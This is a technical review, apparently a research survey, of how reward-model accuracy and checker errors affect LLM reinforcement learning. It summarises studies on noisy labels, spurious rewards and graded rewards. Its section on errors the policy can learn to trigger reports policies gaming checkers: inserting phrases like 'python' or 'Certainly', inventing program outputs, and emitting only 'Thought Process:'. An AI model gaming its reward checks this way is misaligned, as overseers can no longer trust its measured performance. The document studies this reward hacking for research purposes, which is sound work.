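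Shang and colleagues also calculated how much of the best possible gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B has the highest ordinary accuracy for all four policies. Choosing it loses 26% of the gain for the larger Llama policy, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. OffsetBias also has the highest harm-aware accuracy for Qwen, but GRM-Llama-3.2-3B has the highest for the other three policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B is the best choice for both Llama policies, but choosing it loses 22% for OLMo. Its lead over OffsetBias in harm-aware accuracy is only two of the 500 test prompts for the larger Llama policy, four for the smaller one and one for OLMo, so a different sample could easily have reversed these choices.

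Neither measure predicted the worst failures. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo, but it lowered the ground truth reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.95, about five times as much as the other reward models raised it. It also lowered Qwen's reward by 0.97. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, the sixth highest, and its harm-aware accuracy ranked in the middle for both policies that it harmed. RewardBench 2 ranked it second from last, but the reward model ranked last, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the second-largest gain for both OLMo and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

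RewardBench 2 probably predicts poorly for more than one reason. Shang and colleagues emphasise that its prompts and answers differ from those in training. The use of ArmoRM as the ground truth may also contribute. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest official RewardBench 2 score of the 13 reward models, but its policies came tenth to twelfth in ground truth gain. If it scores answers more accurately than ArmoRM does, its justified disagreements with ArmoRM count against it, and policies trained on it look worse than they are.

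To check how much their results depended on ArmoRM, the researchers repeated the comparison for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the Skywork model as ground truth. They also tried another training dataset and, separately, had a GPT model compare the policies' answers before and after training. Harm-aware accuracy kept its advantage in each case.

A further variant gives less weight to test answers that the policy would rarely write, since errors on rare outputs should also matter little. It didn't consistently help, but this is a weak test of the idea because the weights use each answer's average probability per token, which removes most of the differences in probability between answers. If one 100-token answer has a probability of 0.5 per token and another has 0.4, the first is about five billion times as likely but gets only 1.25 times the weight.

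All the test answers in this experiment came from existing datasets, so it didn't measure accuracy on the policy's own outputs. That simpler measure had predicted the order of the trained reward models fairly well in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, and it remains unclear whether harm-aware accuracy would improve on it.

### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Most reward models return only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers, writes an analysis of them and then picks the better one. Ordinary accuracy measures only whether that choice is correct. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues also check the analysis, because a reward model can choose correctly on a test set by relying on features that a policy could exploit.

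In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of suggestions, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but gives the bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such judgments might learn to write bullet points instead of responding to how the user feels.

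The check requires a reference explanation for every pair of answers. A judge model identifies the decisive points in the reference and decides whether the reward model's analysis names them. If $a$ is the accuracy and $s$ is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail this check, the fidelity score is

$$F=a\,(1-s).$$

The fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which both the reward model's verdict and its reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, RRM-32B has an accuracy of 74.7% and Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts have unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's, so RRM-32B's fidelity score is 30.6% and Qwen3-14B's is 44.5%. The first section mentioned these two reward models, whose benchmark results were similar but whose policies diverged.

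Gemini-3-Pro, a language model from Google, wrote the reference explanations and also acted as the judge. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several human annotators. For RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preference pairs, it was given only which answer was better and generated the reasons itself. People also judged 53 of Qwen3-14B's analyses from HelpSteer3, and Gemini-3-Pro matched their decisions with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). This supports its use as a judge but doesn't show that the reasons it generated for the other two datasets are correct.

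The score may also favour reward models that reason like Gemini. When Gemini-3-Pro was tested, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 failed the check, less than half the rate of any other model. Some of that lead may come from agreement with its own explanations. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications, but they argue that the reasons must be fairly objective because strong models from different developers mostly pass the check.

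### How well the fidelity score predicted policies

To test the score, Lai and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen3-8B on several generative reward models. The policy's answer earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a prepared answer from another language model, and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the prepared one also earned −1. The researchers then averaged each policy's results on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and conversation. The Pearson correlations with this average were:

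| Test set | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The paper doesn't state how many reward models these correlations cover, but the HelpSteer3 figures are consistent with seven. They are RRM-32B and three versions each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B: the original model, one trained only to give correct verdicts, and one trained to give correct verdicts for sound reasons. With seven reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation on HelpSteer3 runs from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for the fidelity score. All seven have accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3%, and a range that narrow makes a weak correlation for accuracy more likely.

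The fidelity score's advantage over accuracy depends largely on RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed although its accuracy was ordinary. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score, a difference too small to establish with six reward models. It is still valuable to identify a reward model that ruins its policy, which harm-aware accuracy failed to do for InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. But one collapse isn't enough to tell how reliably the fidelity score would identify other such models.

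Stronger evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same model, one trained on verdicts alone and the other also trained on reasons, with data and settings otherwise equal. The two 8B reward models have almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but the policy averaged 57.6 with the verdict-only version and 59.7 with the version also trained on reasons. For the 14B models, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. Better reasons therefore seem to help even when accuracy barely changes, although the researchers report no error bars.

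The score predicted the effect of training on verdicts alone less well. This training lowered the fidelity score of Qwen3-14B from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy was slightly better. It raised the fidelity score of Qwen3-8B from 39.5% to 40.4%, and the policy was slightly worse. The differences between the policies are at most half a point, so they may be noise.

### More answers per prompt

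Wen and colleagues kept accuracy as the measure and asked how to build a better test set. They again compared accuracy with the normalised drop ratio, the share of the possible gain that a proxy preserves, using the reward models they had trained on partly flipped labels.

With five answers per prompt instead of two, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both increases are smaller than the variation between samples of two-answer test sets, which was 0.04 to 0.05. Replacing accuracy with a rank correlation over the five answers raised the figures to at most 0.68 and 0.69. Calibration error, which measures whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it is right, had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.06.

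Five answers also provide more information than two, so a fair test has to hold the total number of answers or human comparisons constant. For the same number of answers, Wen and colleagues found it generally better to collect more answers per prompt than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then held the number of human comparisons constant. An efficient sorting method can rank five answers with at most seven comparisons, since an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't need to compare A with C. With 700 comparisons, annotators can therefore order either 700 pairs from 700 prompts or 1,000 pairs from 100 prompts.

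The researchers simulated annotators who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. These annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time if the ground truth rewards differ by 1, but only 60% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.2. At equal annotation cost, more answers per prompt improved predictions for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant advantage for PPO. A developer who plans to use PPO therefore has little reason to pay annotators to rank more answers per prompt.

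How well accuracy predicted the policy also depended on the quality of the answers in the test pairs. Wen and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt by ground truth reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted the results of best-of-N, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling answer best predicted those of PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO moves the policy further, towards answers near the top of the ranking, so the reward model must tell those apart. This agrees with the idea behind harm-aware accuracy, since errors among poor answers were less predictive of PPO's results.

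### Prompts that match the training task

Measuring accuracy on the same category of prompts as the policy was evaluated on improved prediction in some cases. In best-of-N sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the result on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. Matching the category also helped for coding, but by less. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts was the worst of the five predictors for mathematics, at 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO training, since all of them change the same policy.

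For PPO, it still matters that the test prompts match the ones the policy trains on. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the reward model's test prompts, either by rephrasing them or by writing new ones in the same category. The Spearman correlation for PPO kept falling as the share rose, whereas rephrasing had less effect on best-of-N. Together with the negative correlations for RewardBench 2 in the experiment by Shang and colleagues, this is a good reason to test a reward model on the policy's training prompts, not just on prompts from the same category.

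### What each measure requires

Razin and colleagues had already averaged reward variance with both kinds of accuracy, and this average predicted the gain well in most of their experiments. The table compares it with the newer measures. The correlations are for policies trained with reinforcement learning, but they come from different reward models and definitions of policy quality, so they can't be used to rank the measures.

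| Measure | Outputs from the policy | Labels and judges | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-aware accuracy | About ten per prompt | Preference labels | 13 | −0.19 to about 0.4 |
| Fidelity score | None | Preference labels, reference explanations and a judge model | 7 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Accuracy with five answers per prompt | None | A ranking of all five answers | 10 | 0.67 |
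| Average of reward variance and accuracy | Several per prompt | Preference labels, including some for the policy's own outputs | 6 | 0.29 to 0.94 |

The researchers who proposed each measure also ran its test. This matters most for the fidelity score, because two of the seven reward models had been trained to do well on it. Harm-aware accuracy had the weakest results, but its test was the largest and used published reward models that nobody had trained with the measure in mind.

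Reward variance is the easiest of these quantities to obtain because it needs no labels, but it can't replace accuracy. The fidelity score has the narrowest use because it can't be applied to a reward model that returns only a number, without reasons to check.

Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to the usefulness of process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that Skywork-PRM-7B had only moderate correctness scores on the ProcessBench benchmark but came first in four of six tasks when helping a language model at test time. The ranking of the reward models also changed with the policy. The survey concludes that developers need to measure test-time performance directly.

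The most direct way to measure how useful a reward model is for reinforcement learning is to train a policy with it. Shang and colleagues used two to four H100 GPUs for each run with policies of one to three billion parameters, and their main comparison took 156 runs. Testing a few reward models on a small policy is therefore feasible, but the results may not carry over to another policy. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, for example, had opposite outcomes with different policies.

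## Experiments that add errors to checkable rewards

Researchers cannot set the accuracy of a learned reward model exactly, so it is hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. They have more control in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with an answer key or run unit tests on generated code, then give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because the rewards are close to exact, researchers can add errors at any rate they choose and keep the original check as the ground truth.

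The published results conflict. Some policies learned almost as well with 40% of the rewards reversed, others lost accuracy when 10% of the answer key was wrong, and one model family improved even when rewards were assigned by coin flip. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the kind of error, the policy and the length of training.

### How random errors scale the update

Let $r^*$ be the correct reward for an output and $r$ the reward that the checker gives. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that pass. If errors depend only on whether the output is correct, the expected reward is

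$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

A policy gradient method subtracts the average reward, so the constant false positive rate (FPR) cancels. The expected update is therefore the update from an exact checker multiplied by Youden's index, $J$, which is the true positive rate minus the FPR.

Suppose a checker passes 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. Then $J$ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the average update is half as large as with an exact checker. Given one correct and one wrong output, the checker scores the correct one higher with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the wrong one higher with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The other 38% are ties. If each tie counts as half, the accuracy is 0.75. In general, this accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$, so with purely random errors it determines the average size of the update relative to an exact checker's.

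Reward variance barely changes when the checker makes these errors. The checker passes 55% of outputs, so the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for an exact checker. Only 0.0625 of that variance comes from the difference between correct and wrong outputs, and the rest is chance. A reward assigned by coin flip has a variance of 0.25 but a $J$ of zero, so variance alone is not enough to judge whether a reward is useful. The noise in each update stays about as large while the signal halves, so estimating the gradient equally reliably takes roughly four times as many outputs.

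### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this scaling does over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, a policy gives either a correct or a wrong answer to a prompt. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, GRPO changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

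Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards, by which GRPO divides. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it is negative, they eventually replace the correct ones, and if it is zero, the policy only drifts. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, random noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome.

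They estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 about doubles the number of steps, but their equation implies a longer delay late in training. With the example checker, going from 50% to 90% correct takes 2.3 times as long as with an exact one, and going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 times as long. As the policy improves, an exact checker's rewards become nearly uniform, so GRPO's division enlarges the few remaining differences. A checker that randomly rejects correct answers keeps the rewards spread out, so the division helps less.

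The conclusion also depends on training without a KL penalty. With the penalty, a weaker signal limits how far the policy can move, however long it trains, so noise also lowers the final accuracy.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty. They reversed the unit test results at fixed rates and averaged five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 problems outside the training set at the first attempt.

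| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. But the runs lasted only 1,410 steps, and the runs with reward errors ended well below the run without them. Rad and colleagues did not determine whether longer training would close the gap.

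The policy collapsed faster than the equation predicts. A $J$ of −0.1 should change the policy more slowly than a $J$ of 0.3, but the policy lost nearly all of its ability at −0.1 and gained two or three points at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing policy writes longer answers. Their software gives a reward of zero to answers that exceed the length limit, which rejects some correct answers and lowers $J$ further.

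False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives. The first stage explains the result better. When a policy is right 12.8% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 with false negatives only and 0.44 with false positives only. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the early steps 2.3 times as large with false negatives only. With groups of eight, they are only about 1.25 times as large, because many groups contain no passes.

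Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a more extreme case of tolerance to errors in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic checks. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. The low starting score suggests that the untrained policy rarely gave its answer in the required form, so part of the gain probably came from learning that form. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

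The effect of random errors also depends on whether they reverse the rewards of whole groups or individual outputs. According to the survey, reversing the rewards of whole groups up to 15% of the time kept the best result within two points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that when every output in a group is correct, flipping all the rewards together leaves them equal, so the group produces no update. If each reward flips independently with probability 0.1, 57% of such groups of eight contain at least one false difference, which GRPO's division then enlarges.

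### Wrong entries in the answer key

Errors in real data are often less random than this. If the answer key has a wrong entry, the checker makes the same mistake every time the problem comes up. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the harm depends on whether the policy ever gives that wrong answer. They call the label inactive if the policy never gives it, in which case all its outputs for the problem fail and it learns nothing from them. If the policy sometimes gives the wrong answer, the label is active, and training makes that answer more likely.

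A rough extension of $J$ shows how much this matters. Suppose a share $w$ of the problems has a wrong label, and a share $f$ of the policy's wrong outputs on those problems matches it. Correct outputs pass only on the other problems, so over the whole dataset

$$J=(1-w)-wf=1-w(1+f).$$

If $f$ is 0, $J$ stays positive until every label is wrong. If $f$ is 0.5, $J$ reaches zero when two thirds of the labels are wrong, and if $f$ is 1, it reaches zero when half are wrong. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard and assumes that whatever the policy learns on one problem carries over to the others.

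Two other groups used active labels and came to opposite conclusions. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, call RLVR robust to moderate noise. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that noisy data seriously harms it.

| Study | Policies | Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
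| Rahman and colleagues | Several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | The policy's own most frequent wrong answer | Little loss in most settings with up to 30% wrong. Qwen kept its gains with up to 70% wrong in maths and science. Qwen on graph problems, and Llama in maths and science, declined from 50%. |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wrong answers from the same model, checked again | Average loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong and 9.8 points with 100% wrong |
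| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Inactive labels, which the policy is unlikely to write | Average score of 44.5 with 10% wrong, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%, compared with 24.8 before training |

The disagreement is partly about what to compare the policy with. Rahman and colleagues mainly ask whether it still improves, while Zhu and Kang compare it with one trained on correct labels. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from only eight correctly labelled problems. Losing a few points from a gain of that size can count as robustness or as clear damage, depending on the comparison.

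Zhu and Kang also dispute the data behind earlier claims. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of training on correct ones on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those labels and found that eight were correct. In some cases the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checking software failed to match equivalent answers written in different notation. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, used software and a GPT-5 judge to compare the labels with those answers, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data. On the remaining 12,769 problems, training on wrong labels ended 9.0 points below training on correct ones.

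The correct labels in the old dataset probably don't account for the whole difference. If the loss grew evenly between 10% and 100% wrong labels, having 16.4% correct labels would account for about 1.5 points, less than half the gap between the two results. Zhu and Kang also changed some training settings. Still, their criticism could apply to other studies that assume a model's rejected answers are wrong, including the one by Rahman and colleagues.

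The policy trained with every label wrong beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt, even though $J$ is negative in that case and the policy should have got worse. Zhu and Kang obtained similar or better results by rewarding any output that put its answer in the required box, whatever the answer was. Training on wrong labels also rewards using the box, because an answer outside it can't match the label. When the models had several attempts per problem, the policy trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

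Labels drawn at random from the numbers 1 to 1,000 did more damage, leaving the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Correct and wrong answers both rarely match such a label, so $J$ is close to zero, and based on $J$ we would expect little change. The cause may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one output in a group of 16 happens to match the label, it receives an advantage of nearly 4, although it is almost certainly wrong.

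### Correcting the update or the labels

Several newer algorithms should help with noisy rewards by correcting biases in the update, discarding groups with uniform rewards, or changing the limit on each step. Zhu and Kang tested five of them with half the labels wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. One of the five, PGFC, adjusts the gradient for known error rates, but it failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates.

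That failure makes sense. Random errors make the expected update too small but don't change its direction, so an algorithm that knows the error rates can restore its size. Wrong labels, however, give updates in the wrong direction on the mislabeled problems and don't affect the others, so no single correction factor works for both.

Real annotation errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that contained mistakes. Five base models of 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate after training on the corrected tasks than after training on the originals. Because the original error rate was so high, this doesn't show what effect a few mistakes would have.

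Yang and colleagues change the labels instead of the update. Early in training, their policy improved about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, because learning carried over between problems. Later, it fell behind on the wrongly labelled ones. Their method therefore replaces a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and has also been the most common over the course of training. With half the labels inactive, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9. On mathematics tests, the average gain across error rates from 10% to 90% was 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones.

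Inactive labels never reward wrong answers, so the large loss without this correction must come from missing signal. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen models learned nearly as much from eight mathematics problems as from 2,048, so the loss may be due more to the fixed length of training than to the smaller number of usable problems.

Yang and colleagues also derive how many wrong labels a policy can withstand early in training. Let $\kappa$ measure how strongly an update on a correctly labelled problem raises the correct answer to a mislabelled one, and let $G_c$ and $G_n$ be the average sizes of the advantages on the two groups of problems. Correct answers gain on the wrong labels as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

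$$w_c=\frac{\kappa\,G_c}{\kappa\,G_c+G_n}.$$

If the advantages are equally large, the limit is 50% for $\kappa=1$ and 20% for $\kappa=0.25$. A policy that generalises well from one problem to another can therefore tolerate more errors.

### Why Qwen and Llama respond differently

Differences in earlier training probably explain much of the gap between the model families. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on about a trillion additional tokens of mathematical text before any reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues found that the training reward of models with this kind of preparation rose slowly, and that these models kept improving on new problems. When trained on eight problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to approach its maximum reward, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 and gained much less on the tests.

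Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether the steps of each solution supported its final answer. Llama's correct answers passed this test less often than Qwen's, which suggests that Llama memorised many of the answers.

To test whether preparation causes the difference, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions alone didn't lead to a meaningful gain with that much noise, and training on the mathematics followed by solutions without the reasoning led to only a modest one.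 One model's tolerance for errors is therefore a poor guide to that of a model with different preparation, even one with the same architecture.

### Random rewards that improved a policy

*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had no connection to the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer and harder mathematics competition.

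A random reward has a $J$ of zero, so it shouldn't change the policy in expectation. One explanation for why it can is clipping, a feature of PPO and GRPO that stops an update from moving a token's probability too far from its previous value. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would reach 1 before it rose by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it. Under random rewards, this asymmetry can favour whatever the policy already does often. Shao and colleagues argue that, in Qwen2.5-Math, the favoured behaviour is reasoning in the style of computer code, which suits these problems.

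*Rate or Fate?* proves that clipping does not affect the average direction of learning if the steps are small enough, so this explanation requires larger steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over its possible outputs) without using any information in the rewards. Gupta and Joshi also report an argument that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal and that model strength matters more, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

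Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If the model has already memorized the answers, training may bring them out without teaching it to solve the problems.

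*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this mechanism inside Qwen2.5 models and links certain layers to a switch from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the analysis is meant to explain, because the model could also have got such questions right by learning to reason better.

These explanations are compatible. Clipping could make the policy more consistent, and on a contaminated test, a more consistent policy could recall memorized answers more often. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, coin-flip rewards raised a Qwen model's score on Python problems by only 0.6 points, which fits the idea that the effect depends on the task.

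Gains on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence that a reward was informative, at least for Qwen2.5-Math models. This affects much of the literature on noise, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang's comparison is less affected, since they also found losses on competition problems released after their base model.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

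A policy can learn to cause systematic reward errors, which depend on some feature of its output, but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in a setting where they controlled every error. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimal numbers for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With an exact checker, both models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%.

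| Error in the checker | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, 20% or 50% | Slower rise, mostly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects all correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct number | Rise stops early |
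| Accepts every output containing "Certainly" | Rise stops early |
| Accepts every output containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

Systematic false negatives did little harm. When the checker rejected answers written in English, nearly all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can adapt this way only if some correct outputs still pass, so it would learn nothing in a subject where the checker rejected every answer.

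Systematic false positives were more dangerous because training made the policy produce them more often. Suppose that at the start of training, all correct outputs pass and 10% of wrong outputs also pass because they contain the accepted word. Then $J$ is 0.9, which is high. As training makes the word more common, more wrong outputs pass and $J$ falls towards zero. For the checker that accepted nearby numbers, the false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50, after which almost every output earned the same reward and learning stalled. The formula for $J$ still applies at each step, but a value measured before training doesn't hold for the whole run.

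Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" by what else the policy does when it uses the word. With "Certainly", it added a polite opening and then did the arithmetic as before. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the program's result. To measure this, they define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

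where $S_t$ is the set of outputs containing the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage under the exact checker. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than average.

They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one tended to stop progress early. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could also spread, because training on correct answers made them more common. Rare phrases with a negative one mostly disappeared before they could do harm. A developer could estimate a phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training, but only for phrases already suspected of being triggers.

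The number of errors a checker made did not reliably predict how well it trained a policy. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearby numbers and cut its accepted range in half, so that it accepted numbers on only one side of the correct answer. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse policies than the original, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that accepting errors on one side pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

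Using the exact checker for one step in ten mostly prevented the early stop, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Checkers with natural errors

The same pattern appears with errors that nobody added deliberately, although policies don't exploit every loophole. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a language model judge that tended to accept typical openings of a solution. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps, apparently because the policy found no easy way to produce more of them.

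For checkers too, accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore only a rough guide to usefulness as a reward. The survey reports one comparison in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse and judges with at least 92% improved it. But when xVerify, a trained checker, replaced the far less accurate rule-based Math-Verify as the reward, the policy improved by only 0.8 points.

Short training runs can give a misleading picture of both kinds of error. They exaggerate the lasting harm of random errors, since a policy that learns more slowly because of them hasn't had time to catch up. They can also end before exploitation appears. In two experiments in the survey, the training reward began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250 with a logic checker and about step 450 with a fine-tuned judge.

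## Experiments comparing pass-or-fail, partial and graded rewards

Even an error-free pass-or-fail checker gives all passing outputs one reward and all failing outputs another. A graded reward makes more distinctions, but whether they help the policy depends on which outputs they separate and how reliable they are.

### What a pass mark keeps and loses

Suppose that the quality of a policy's outputs varies evenly between 0 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/12. A reward divides this range into $k$ equally wide grades and gives each output the average quality of its grade. The variance that remains within a grade is $1/(12k^2)$, so the reward keeps a share of

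$$1-\frac{1}{k^2}$$

of the variance in quality. Two grades keep 75%, five keep 96% and ten keep 99%. By this measure, going beyond five grades adds very little.

Two grades do this well only when half of the outputs pass. With a pass rate of $p$, the share is $3p(1-p)$, which falls from 75% when half of the outputs pass to 14% when 95% do. A fixed pass mark therefore becomes less informative as the policy improves. In a group of $n$ independent outputs, the chance that all get the same verdict, so that GRPO gets no training signal, is $p^n+(1-p)^n$. With eight outputs, this chance is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50% and 66% at 95%. Sampling 64 outputs lowers the 66% to 4%, but requires eight times as much sampling. Raising the pass mark until only half of the outputs pass brings the share back to 75%.

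A pass mark can also be too high from the start. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored medical answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 outputs passed, though some of the others reached about 90% of the possible rubric score. The outputs were in groups of six, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups contained a pass, and at least 97.9% produced no update. Two graded versions of the reward gave 62.2% of outputs a reward above zero.

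According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward is enough if the task is truly pass-or-fail and the policy already succeeds sometimes. The calculation implies that the policy also must not succeed almost every time.

### Half credit for one of two instructions

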